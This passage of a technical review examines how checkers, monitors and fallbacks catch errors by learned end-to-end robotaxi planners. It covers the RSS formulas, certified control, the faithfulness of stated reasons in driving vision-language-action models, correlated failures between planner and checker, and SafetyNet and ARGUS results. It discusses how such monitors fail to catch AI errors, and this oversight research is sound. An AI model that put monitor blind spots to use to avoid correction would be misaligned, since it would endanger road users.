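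Suppose the true gap is 22 metres but the perception software reports 28. Because 28 is more than 25.7, the checker approves a trajectory that keeps this gap. If the bad case happens, the robotaxi hits the front car at about 5.4 metres per second, or roughly 20 km/h. The checker applied the right formula correctly, but the gap it was given was wrong.

An error in speed can have the same effect. If the perception software measures the 22-metre gap correctly but estimates the front car's speed at 17 metres per second instead of 15, the required gap falls to 21.7 metres, and the checker again approves the trajectory.

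The result also depends on assumed values that sensors cannot measure. If engineers assume the robotaxi will brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap drops to 9.7 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers to settle such values with regulators, because very cautious values would make the car confuse other drivers and block traffic.

### Where the description of the road comes from

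The checker can most easily get its object list from the planner's own network. A structured end-to-end model already produces one, and Waymo says it uses such structured representations for validation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, found that many influential end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate representations, although some of these are internal features that a person could not read. The drawback is that if the network wrongly places the car in front at 28 metres, the checker uses the same wrong distance as the planner.

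A separate perception system might measure 22 metres and reject the trajectory. But Chow, Richmond and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, argue that separate perception does not solve the problem. The researchers, from MIT and two other institutions, say that a runtime monitor (their term for a checker) should have three properties:

- It should be verifiable, meaning simple enough for engineers to prove correct or test exhaustively.
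- It should be honest, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action really is a risk.
- It should be sound, meaning that it keeps the car safe across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

They conclude that an ordinary monitor cannot be honest, sound and simple enough to verify all at once. Falling snow shows why, because lidar receives reflections from snowflakes as well as from solid obstacles. A simple monitor could count nearby reflections and brake when the count exceeds some threshold. With a low threshold it would brake for snow on an empty road, and with a high one it might miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle would be both honest and sound, but engineers would probably find it too complicated to verify.

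Each existing system lacks at least one of the properties. Automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sound. RSS can be honest and sound if it uses the car's full perception system, but nobody can verify that perception system. Chow and colleagues describe RSS monitoring as the last phase of planning rather than as a separate trusted program, so it is less like a Simplex checker than one would expect from the formulas.

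This argument rests on examples, and its strength depends on how much a developer wants to claim. Chow and colleagues want a monitor that engineers can prove correct, and no large neural network meets that standard today. A developer who claims only that the car will crash rarely could accept a learned second perception system with a low measured error rate. Chow and colleagues agree that imperfect monitors are useful but don't consider them sufficient to ensure safety. The developer would still have to show how often both systems miss the same object.

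### Making the planner supply the evidence

Chow and colleagues propose an alternative called certified control, which relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main driving software has to assemble a certificate containing the proposed action and selected sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main software can choose among them but cannot invent or alter them. A small monitor then checks whether the readings justify the action.

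With lidar, each reflection shows that nothing blocked the straight line between the sensor and the point that reflected the light. If these lines cover the lane ahead without wide gaps, the lane cannot contain an obstacle above a certain size. The main software can use any method to recognise snowflakes and leave them out. If it mistakes a real obstacle for snow and leaves it out, the coverage will have a wide gap and the monitor will reject the certificate.

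Chow and colleagues tried this on a tenth-scale car, using falling confetti to simulate snow. The monitor correctly let the car continue when there was enough space ahead. They then deliberately misconfigured the main software to filter out thin obstacles and used plastic cables to represent fallen branches. The monitor blocked the car. The monitor had 82 lines of code, and the software that built the certificate had 2,231. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, since all but 167 of the 2,231 lines came from standard libraries, but 82 lines is few enough to inspect.

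The farther away an object is, the wider it must be for a certificate to rule it out. With the settings the researchers describe, a valid certificate rules out anything at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, which they give as the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At 96 metres, it can rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. In the same proportion, it would rule out anything wider than about 14 centimetres at 15 metres, the stopping distance in the earlier example of the child on the scooter. The monitor would therefore detect her if she were in the lane and within stopping distance. Before she entered the lane, the certificate would show only that the lane was empty, not whether she was about to ride into it. Chow and colleagues suggest that certificates could include RSS criteria for crossing traffic, but they did not build this.

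Camera evidence was weaker. In a second test, the certificate contained a signed image and the lane lines the software found in it. The monitor checked that the lines were parallel, the right distance apart and present in the image. It caught several mistakes in recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected certificates when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, so the researchers added lidar points to show that a line lay on the ground. But the monitor then had to rely on the main software's estimate of where the ground was.

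The lidar certificate, at least, does not seem to require a main controller whose design engineers can justify with a logical argument. Chow and colleagues assume such a controller and contrast it with end-to-end learning. But the certificate's evidence concerns the road, so a separate program could take an opaque planner's trajectory and look for the lidar points that support it. If that program chose the points badly, the car would stop more often, but the monitor would not approve a blocked lane.

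This makes certified control promising for a monolithic planner, within narrow limits. The method needs a sensor that measures distance directly, which a camera-only car lacks. The lidar version also cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. None of the developer accounts discussed earlier mentions such a certificate.

### Whether readable outputs reflect what the planner used

A checker that reads the planner's object list needs the list to match the road. Whether the planner itself uses the list also matters, because engineers may trust the list on the grounds that a car that drives well must be perceiving well. If the planner hardly uses the list, the list could get worse without the driving getting worse, so good driving would be poor evidence that the checker has good information.

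Some research systems seem to plan largely without their readable outputs. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) builds on ParaDrive, a design in which the planner runs independently of the auxiliary tasks trained alongside it. The researchers removed some auxiliary tasks because they slowed the system and did not clearly improve driving in early closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports that engineers can remove selected modules from a structured end-to-end system and preserve its closed-loop performance.

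These results show that a planner can work without some modules, but not that it ignores the modules it has. Neither experiment tested this directly by changing one decoded object, for example moving the child two metres to the left, and measuring whether the trajectory changed.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this type of test on written reasons in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They studied four models that take camera images, write what the car should do and why, and then produce a trajectory. They edited the written reason, for instance changing a nudge to the left around a stopped truck into a nudge to the right, and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same images. They subtracted the effect of rewording the reason without changing its meaning, then compared the remaining change in the trajectory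 with the effect of blanking the cameras.

Changing the meaning of a model's written reason had a fairly small effect on its trajectory. The largest effect was in Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model, where rewriting the decision moved the trajectory by an average of 0.64 metres, or 19 percent of the change caused by blanking the cameras. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reason or replacing it with meaningless filler had more effect than changing its meaning.

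A small effect from editing the text is not necessarily a fault. If the cameras show a truck on the right and the edited text puts it on the left, a planner that ignores the text is safer than one that follows it. But the result still means that an engineer shouldn't treat the text as a record of why the car steered as it did.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited reasons with their trajectories. When AutoVLA's reason stated a move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. The measure may explain part of that poor result, because a car that nudges right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left.

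AutoVLA's reasons therefore usually agree with its trajectories, yet changing those reasons hardly affects the trajectories. Both probably come from the same interpretation of the scene, so they agree without one causing the other. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make the general point that consistency between reasons and actions is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model can compute its trajectory through one process and write a matching explanation through another.

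The researchers tried to make the reasoning more faithful by training a critic, called Pinocchio, to detect contradictions between the scene, the reasoning steps and the action. Rewarding a driving model for avoiding such contradictions raised its faithfulness score by 4 percent over the leading existing method and by 18 percent over training on trajectory error alone. The model also responded better to rare, artificially edited scenes. However, the researchers' own argument implies that a higher consistency score cannot establish that the reasons caused the actions.

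Good answers about a scene are not a reliable sign of good planning either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone if the green light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across the models, scores on the questions had no statistically detectable relation to the accuracy of the trajectories, though a sample this small could have missed a moderate one.

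When Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that a model had given as its reason, the object was consistently absent from the new reason. The stated reasons therefore reflected what was visible, even though the trajectory sometimes failed to carry out the manoeuvre in the new statement. A checker could make some use of these reasons, provided it did not treat them as an account of the planner's decision.

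### A network that can decide only through named concepts

Motional, a robotaxi developer, and MIT tried to build the missing connection into the network. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a component called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) to a learned planner. It converts the planner's internal numbers into named concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the final stage must choose a trajectory from those concepts alone. Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), reports that the resulting planner's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1 percent.

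In tests with a safety driver, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver thought the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

*System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, from MIT News, describes a car whose planner chose a trajectory that would have hit a cyclist. Emergency braking reliably stopped the car, and the driver assumed that the planner had seen the cyclist. The fallback worked as intended, with a simple backup catching a learned planner's mistake. But a working fallback can also hide a bad planner, because the stop looked like good planning from the driver's seat.

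The concepts CW-Net gives as explanations help cause the trajectory, but they can still be false, as with the stopped vehicle it stated near the cone. MIT News reports that training on 130 million labelled scenes lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but gives no error rate.

The concepts would also be hard for a checker to use, because the RSS formula needs a distance and two speeds, and "close to cyclist" provides neither. Motional's planner also took an object list as its input, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work in a model that starts from raw sensor data, where a checker most needs a readable description.

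### Physical limits and matters of judgement

Even with a perfect description of the road, some checks are much easier than others.

| Question for the checker | What it needs to know | Is there a factual answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the car physically follow this path? | The trajectory and the car's limits | Yes |
| Is the path clear now? | Where objects are | Yes |
| Is the gap to the car in front long enough? | Positions, speeds and assumptions about braking | Yes, once someone has set the assumptions |
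| Will the child ride into the road? | Her position and speed, and a forecast | Only afterwards |
| Should the car yield here? | Traffic law and other drivers' intentions | Often not |

*HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a hazard analysis by NVIDIA engineers, shows how much of the risk may fall outside the easy rows. It adapts two standard methods to end-to-end driving. Failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a priority number. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An end-to-end model would normally appear in such a tree as a single box, so the engineers divided a reference design, assembled from published models, into its internal stages.

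Two failures received the highest priority number, 252. In one, the model detects obstacles that aren't there because engineers compressed it to run on a car's computer. In the other, it mispredicts how other road users will move. Physically impossible manoeuvres, such as a 90-degree turn at highway speed, scored 150.

The engineers then added two checks. A "safety evaluator" applies physics and fixed rules to the trajectory to catch the impossible manoeuvres. A "policy monitor" handles the two highest-scoring failures by estimating the model's uncertainty and looking for inconsistent predictions. A third component then chooses the trajectory with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks.

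On paper, the additions cut the top scores from 252 to 63. The whole reduction comes from lowering the detection score from 4 to 1, the best possible value, which the engineers also gave every other mitigation in their table. These scores rest on expert judgement, and the analysis includes no test of the policy monitor. The analysis helps identify where an end-to-end design needs protection, but it doesn't show that the protection works.

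Mobileye similarly distinguishes perception from driving decisions. Engineers can count perception errors because two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead. But two people may disagree about whether the robotaxi should yield to another car at an intersection, since one may think it safer to wait and the other that waiting would block traffic. Mobileye also gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars, where the safest possible car would crawl in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out. No human drives that way, because society accepts some risk so that people can get around.

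RSS is meant to avoid predicting what people will do by assuming the worst within set bounds. This works well for following distance, because a car can brake only so hard. For the hidden child, someone has to decide how fast she might plausibly emerge, and a small change in that number could mean the car drives at 10 km/h instead of 30. Mobileye wants regulators to define this "reasonable risk" formally. An engineer could then prove that the checker respects the bounds, though the proof would not show that the bounds were well chosen.

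A learned checker could avoid some of the needless braking that worst-case bounds cause. But where reasonable drivers disagree about who should yield, its output would only be another interpretation of the situation.

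## Do the checker and the planner fail independently?

A checker that perceives the road separately adds little safety if it fails to detect the same child as the planner. Mobileye bases much of its safety argument on a calculation of how much additional systems improve safety when their errors are independent.

### Three parts that fail separately

*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, describes a design called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary produces an answer, such as where the lane runs, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If it is, the car uses that answer. Otherwise, the car uses a separate answer from the fallback. In a robotaxi, the planner is the primary and the checker is the guardian.

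The design extends majority voting to questions with more than two answers. Mobileye gives the example of a camera, a radar and a lidar that each decide whether the car should brake. Since the only answers are yes and no, at least two of the three must agree. But three systems that each estimate where the lane is may give three different answers, with no majority.

Suppose that on any given occasion each part fails with probability $e$, and that the failures are independent. The combination then fails in three cases:

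- The primary is wrong and the guardian approves it, with probability $e^2$.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is also wrong, with probability $e^2(1-e)$.
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it anyway, and the fallback is wrong, with probability $e^2(1-e)$.

The total is:

$$e^2 + 2e^2(1-e) = 3e^2 - 2e^3$$

A two-out-of-three vote has the same probability of failure, $3e^2 - 2e^3$. This is the sum of the probability that exactly two voters are wrong, $3e^2(1-e)$, and the probability that all three are, $e^3$.

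If each of the three parts fails once in 10,000 occasions, the combination fails about 3 times in 100 million, which makes it more than 3,000 times as reliable as any one part.

Now suppose that 1 percent of each part's failures have a cause that makes all three fail together. Since each part fails on 1 in 10,000 occasions, these shared failures happen once in a million. Independent failures account for about 3 in 100 million, so shared failures outnumber them about thirty to one. The combination is still about 100 times as reliable as a single part, but most of the benefit of independence is lost. To make shared failures as rare as independent ones, engineers would have to limit them to about 3 in every 10,000 of each part's failures.

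Even if the common cause makes only the primary and the guardian fail together, the car follows a bad trajectory, however good the fallback is.

This is a serious problem for a safety case that multiplies failure rates. A developer could test each part separately, measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for each, and claim a rate of 3 in 100 million for the whole system. The tests would give the same results if 1 percent of the failures were shared, but the system's true failure rate would then be more than thirty times the claimed one. Better parts would not close the gap, because halving each part's failure rate $e$ cuts the system's failures from independent errors to a quarter but those from shared errors only to a half.

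### How learned systems come to share failures

A planner and a learned checker can have much in common even if they run on separate computers. The table shows how each shared element could cause both to miss the child on the scooter.

| Shared element | How both could miss the child | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Low sun dazzles the only camera that can see her | Different kinds of sensor |
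| Training data | Both networks learned from recordings with few children on scooters | Recordings from different places and fleets |
| Labels | The labelling software often marked a rider beside a van as part of the van | Labels from different sources |
| Pretrained backbone, a general-purpose network that developers reuse as a starting point | Its internal features barely distinguish a small rider from the vehicle behind her | Separate pretraining |
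| Development team | Engineers assumed in both programs that children enter the road at walking pace | Separate teams and separately written requirements |

A hand-written checker avoids some of these problems because it has no training data or backbone of its own. But if it reads an object list from a neural network, it still depends on that network's training data, labels and backbone.

A second perception system reveals an error in the first only if it does not make the same error at the same time, as *The Safety Shell* (2023) observes in comparing several designs of this kind. For one design that combines the two systems' outputs, the paper also lists the risk that their development becomes intertwined. This could easily happen at a company where the engineers share tools and fix bugs together.

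Waymo's world decoder generates both the trajectories and the signals used to validate them, so a mistake in the encoders' output can affect both. The signals may still reveal errors that arise after encoding, such as a trajectory that would hit a cyclist whose path the decoder forecast correctly.

Waymo's validation layer may have other sources of information, so it does not necessarily miss whatever the planner misses. But Waymo's description of the layer as "separate" does not show that it fails independently.

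### Mobileye's separate channels

Mobileye tries to prevent shared failures by dividing its perception system by sensor type. Its *True Redundancy* describes two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar, that each build a complete model of the car's surroundings. Developers commonly merge data from all three sensors into one model instead. Mobileye has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that uses only radar and lidar. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that the system for the company's planned robotaxi service also runs independent sensing systems in parallel.

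In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua compares the two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket. He argues that the chance of both crashing at once is probably the product of their separate chances. That is plausible for software crashes, but a shared cause, such as falling into water, would disable both phones.

Shashua estimates that human drivers in the United States go about 50,000 hours between crashes that injure someone. He wants robotaxis to go 1,000 times longer, or 50 million hours, because a fleet of 100,000 cars that was only ten times better than human drivers would have such a crash every day. If each hour counts as one occasion, two independent channels could reach this target by each failing about once in 7,000 hours, since 7,000 squared is roughly 50 million. But if the channels shared 1 percent of their failures, both would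 fail together about once in 700,000 hours, which is about 70 times the target rate.

Mobileye's reduction in testing depends on the same multiplication. The company says a fused system would need hundreds of millions of hours of test data after each software update, while separate channels would need tens of thousands.

These channels should have fewer failures in common than two camera networks would, because the first has to infer distance from perspective, shading and motion, whereas the second uses radar and lidar to measure it directly. The first channel might mistake a picture of a road on the back of a lorry for a real road, but the second should not. However, a van that hides the child from the cameras may well hide her from the lidar too, and heavy snow can impair both.

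The channels might also be trained on the same labels. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe a system that labels recordings automatically and can use both what happened later in the recording and data from an expensive sensor, such as a 360-degree lidar. They don't say which channels are trained on these labels. If the camera channel is, any object that the labelling lidar regularly misses would also be missing from the camera channel's training labels.

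Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue that training one network on all the sensors together wastes the redundancy they could provide. In their simplified model, three sensors each have an error rate of $e$. Radar and lidar are easy to learn from, and the camera is hard. If engineers train a separate network for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error rate falls to the order of $e^2$. A network trained end to end on all three sensors stays at $e$ for about $1/e$ times as long as it would take to train a network on the camera alone. The likely reason is that the network soon learns to rely on the easy sensors, so using the camera data improves its answers only in the rare cases where those sensors are wrong.

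This suggests that end-to-end training can weaken redundancy even when the sensors fail independently. But the result comes from a small artificial problem with independent errors built in, so it can't show how independent real sensors are or how a large driving network behaves. Mobileye's own architecture includes some end-to-end learning, in an additional output that produces control commands directly. The presentation describes this output as acceptable as a redundant component with a low mean time between failures.

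*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a related design in a production car, the BMW Personal Pilot L3. The system computes safety constraints separately from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback trajectory if the car's state violates two or more of them. Requiring two violations prevents a single faulty sensor from stopping the car unnecessarily, but the car may not switch when only one channel detects a hazard.

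The framework also explains a condition in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. Engineers may assign a lower integrity level to each of two redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. A radar that often misses stationary obstacles could not meet this condition, even if a camera detected the obstacles it missed.

Separate channels deal with perception errors. The multiplication is harder to apply to errors of judgement because, as Mobileye argues, people can disagree about whether a driving decision was wrong. Without agreement on what counts as a failure, nobody can calculate $e$ for the planner or count how often the planner and checker fail together. Mobileye therefore applies the multiplication to perception and relies on its RSS formulas for driving decisions.

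End-to-end learning makes this division difficult. If a monolithic planner drives at the child, engineers have no object list they can use to determine whether it failed to detect her or predicted that she would stop. Two learned systems may also learn the same bad judgement. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz point out that most drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping, so a network that imitates them may learn to do the same. A checker trained on the same recordings might then approve the incomplete stop.

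### Experiments on shared failures

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the classic experiment on independence, which did not involve machine learning. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a version of the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

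Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The two universities had different teachers and computers, but in a preliminary analysis, all of the common faults involved programs from both. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one possible arrangement when testing whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the instructions, which had been used in earlier research and corrected. Some parts of the problem may have been harder than others.

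Roads are also harder to drive in some conditions than in others, which can make even systems with nothing in common fail together. Suppose a planner and a checker each fail once in 100,000 occasions in dry weather and once in 1,000 in heavy rain, that a tenth of all occasions are rainy, and that their failures are independent within each kind of weather. Averaged over all weather, each fails about once in 9,200 occasions, so multiplying these rates gives a joint failure about once in 84 million. The true figure is once in 10 million, because nearly all the failures of both systems happen in the rain.

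Knight and Leveson wrote that redundancy through several versions of a program might still achieve the required reliability, though the improvement would be smaller than independence would predict. Their experiment covered one small problem.

A recent repeat of the experiment supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to coding agents built on 23 different models. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

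Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been less than one. The groups varied widely, and more than two thirds of the possible groups never failed at all. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for using several versions, but it is much weaker evidence for multiplying their failure rates.

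Different language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two large collections of test results. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in one collection and 60 percent in the other, around twice the baseline or more. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If this also holds for driving, improving both the planner and the checker may make them fail less often but share more of the failures that remain.

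It is less clear whether a second supplier would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with shared characteristics tended to make more of the same errors. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which models estimated quantities, did not detect a difference in error correlation between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Across all pairs, the correlation was about 0.65 on the more robust measures.

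When models make correlated mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but it was often outvoted. The same could happen in a car. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a voter that excludes perception models whose output deviates significantly from the others. If all but one of the models miss a child, the voter could exclude the one that detected her. The design also includes a perception path without AI, which gives the car another chance to detect her.

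The measurements closest to driving perception come from small image-recognition problems. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks to recognise handwritten characters and objects in small photographs. They gave the networks different training data, architectures and starting weights, but the errors of the most diverse networks still had a correlation close to 0.60. At that correlation, if two networks fail equally rarely, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60 percent of the time. In the earlier example, where the parts shared 1 percent of their failures, the correlation would be only about 0.01.

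The researchers then tried to make the networks disagree. A special training objective reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. To imitate separate sensors, the researchers also showed each network a three-dimensional digit from a different side. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the combined system still performed much worse than it would have if the networks had been independent.

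That result gives Mobileye's approach some support, because different views helped more than different networks did. But five pictures of a digit resemble one another more than a camera image resembles a radar signal, so real channels might do considerably better. They might do worse on a road where fog or a parked van affects every sensor. Gottschalk and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

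No one appears to have published measurements from real driving of how often a planner and its checker, or a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel, miss the same hazard. Mobileye and Waymo don't give such a figure in their accounts. Independence is therefore unproven for robotaxis, and the results from other fields are a good reason not to assume it.

### What a developer would have to measure

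The most useful number is the share of the planner's dangerous trajectories that the checker approves. The checker's overall error rate can't substitute for it, because a checker that is right about millions of easy scenes may still fail in the few where the planner also fails. A developer would also need to report this share separately for rain, darkness, busy junctions and other difficult conditions, because a good average could hide a cluster of joint failures.

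The developer also has to find the dangerous trajectories that the checker approved. The car's own logs may not reveal them, because neither the planner nor the checker flagged a problem. Waiting for crashes would miss every case in which a collision was avoided by luck, such as when a child happened to stop in time. The developer would need another source, such as people reviewing randomly chosen recordings, or offline software that also uses what happened afterward and was not trained on the same labels.

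The amount of driving required depends on the claim. After $n$ trials without a failure, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. Suppose the planner proposes something dangerous once every 10,000 miles. If the checker and fallback stop 30 such proposals without a miss, the developer can claim with that confidence that they stop at least nine out of ten. Encountering 30 proposals takes about 300,000 miles, which a large fleet covers quickly.

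Showing that only one in 1,000 dangerous proposals gets through requires about 3,000 such proposals without a miss, or 30 million miles. The developer could use the same distance to show directly, without assuming independence, that dangers get through less than once in 10 million miles. Proving that the multiplication is valid therefore takes as much testing as the multiplication was supposed to avoid. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, came to a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it instead.

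Engineers can get evidence faster by planting faults. They could delete the child from the planner's object list, corrupt the features that the encoder passes on, or blind one camera, and record whether the checker still rejects the trajectory. These tests would show directly whether the checker depends on the damaged part, but not how often such damage occurs in traffic, and they could not cover a shared weakness the engineers had not thought of. The results would also apply only to the versions tested, because retraining either the planner or the checker can change which hazards both miss.

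## What have tests and road use shown about fallbacks around learned planners?

Rejecting a dangerous trajectory helps only if the car then does something safer. Since at least 2021, researchers have been testing what happens after the rejection, mostly in simulation. In two later cases involving robotaxis on public roads, the fallback itself caused trouble.

### SafetyNet and its 95 percent

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a test by Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, in which a learned planner with a hand-written fallback drove a car in downtown San Francisco. The planner learned by imitating 300 hours of human driving. It was not end to end, because it received a detailed map and an object list from separate perception software.

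The checker rejected a trajectory if the car could not physically follow it, if it broke a traffic rule such as stopping at a red light, or if it came too close to the predicted positions of other road users. After a rejection, the software generated a set of simple trajectories along the lane. Some held a steady speed, some kept a distance from the vehicle in front, and some were emergency stops. These went through the same checks, and the car took the one closest to the planner's original proposal:

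$$\tau = \arg\min_{\tau^i} \lVert \bar{\tau} - \tau^i \rVert_2$$

Here $\bar{\tau}$ is the rejected trajectory and each $\tau^i$ is a candidate that passed. If the planner proposed driving on towards the child on the scooter, the car would probably slow down just enough to pass the checks, because an emergency stop is further from the rejected trajectory. This makes the ride smoother but leaves little margin if the checks are slightly wrong.

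The 95 percent reduction in collisions comes from simulation. Vitelli and colleagues replayed recorded city driving in 25-second scenes. Other vehicles could brake for the car but otherwise followed their recorded paths. The planner alone had 91.5 collisions per 1,000 miles, and adding the fallback cut this to 4.6. Coming within five centimetres of an object or the edge of the road also counted as a collision.

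By that definition, the planner alone collided about every 11 miles, so the fallback had many easy mistakes to correct, often corners cut too closely. A better planner would make fewer such mistakes, and the same fallback might then prevent a smaller share of the remaining collisions. The simulated objects also came from the car's own recorded perception, so any pedestrian the software had missed was absent from the simulation. The result is good evidence that simple rules can identify and replace a bad trajectory when the object list is right, but it doesn't show what happens when the list is wrong.

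Uncomfortable braking fell by 92 percent, so the fallback did not get its result by constantly braking hard. But the car fell well behind the recorded human driver 29.5 percent more often, which Vitelli and colleagues considered a necessary trade-off. They also found that collisions stayed low however little data the planner had trained on, and concluded that developers could safely deploy even immature planners this way. That conclusion seems too strong, because the system still collided once every 217 miles in simulation.

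One of the remaining failures shows how approving a trajectory can limit what the fallback can do later. The checker set no limit on how close the car could come to the lane boundary, so it accepted a trajectory that ran near the centre of the road. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it. In Simplex terms, the checker had let the car leave the recoverable states before there was any sign of a problem.

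The road test covered a little over 150 miles with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9 percent of the driving time. At the simulated rates, the planner alone would have had about 14 collisions over that distance, and the planner with its fallback 0.7. A test of that length can show that the system works on a real street, but even with no collisions it could not confirm the simulated rate.

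### Where the replacement trajectory comes from

Later experiments put similar protection around other learned planners, most of them end-to-end models. They differ mainly in what replaces a rejected trajectory.

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate hand-written driver that can take over from the learned planner. The system has its own camera-based perception network so that it can work with end-to-end models of different designs. It projects the motion of everything nearby three seconds ahead, treating other vehicles as larger than they are to allow for errors. If several checks in quick succession find a hazard, the hand-written driver steers around obstacles and adjusts the speed until the learned planner's trajectories have looked safe for 20 checks in a row. It also takes over when the learned planner has stopped for no good reason, a problem that a fallback limited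 to braking could not fix.

Wang and colleagues tested Argus in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes full of hazards such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars. Adding Argus to UniAD, a widely studied end-to-end model, raised the share of routes completed without a violation from 14 to 40 percent. Across three models and two benchmarks, Argus prevented 64 percent of violations, which included missed stop signs and stalling. The researchers also report that driving scores rose by 150 percent on average, but this figure combines a 54 percent gain in Bench2Drive with a 247 percent gain on a harder benchmark, where the models had started below 1 point out of 100 and never completed a route.

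The researchers then gave Argus the exact position of every object, which is possible only in a simulator. UniAD's collisions fell only a little further, from 4.90 to 3.90 per kilometre. Most of the remaining collisions therefore had a cause other than position errors, such as a wrong forecast, a late takeover or a situation that no driver could have escaped. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that the car is always safe or recovers within one time step, but it assumes accurate perception and dynamics, and these collisions show how much the proof depends on the assumption about dynamics.

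Intervening in time would be harder on a real road than in the simulator, which pauses until the software finishes. Argus's monitor took about 0.37 seconds to process each set of images, and Argus takes over only after at least four warnings. Four checks take about a second and a half, during which the car in the scooter example would cover nearly 15 of the 25 metres to the child.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CLRE, a system that repairs the learned planner's trajectory instead of handing over to another driver. CLRE generates up to ten variations of the trajectory that trade progress against distance from other road users. It discards any that would pass within five centimetres of a road user's predicted position and picks the best of the rest. If none is left, the car follows the middle of its route at its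 current speed, and a forward radar limits the speed and can trigger full braking.

The predictions come from the planner that CLRE is correcting, so the planner's errors can carry over into CLRE's corrections, but the radar does not depend on the planner. In a trial on 36 routes, removing the radar limits and the associated braking control raised collisions from 10 to 16, and removing the clearance check raised them to 17. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a crude independent sensor can prevent about as many collisions as a careful check of the planner's forecasts.

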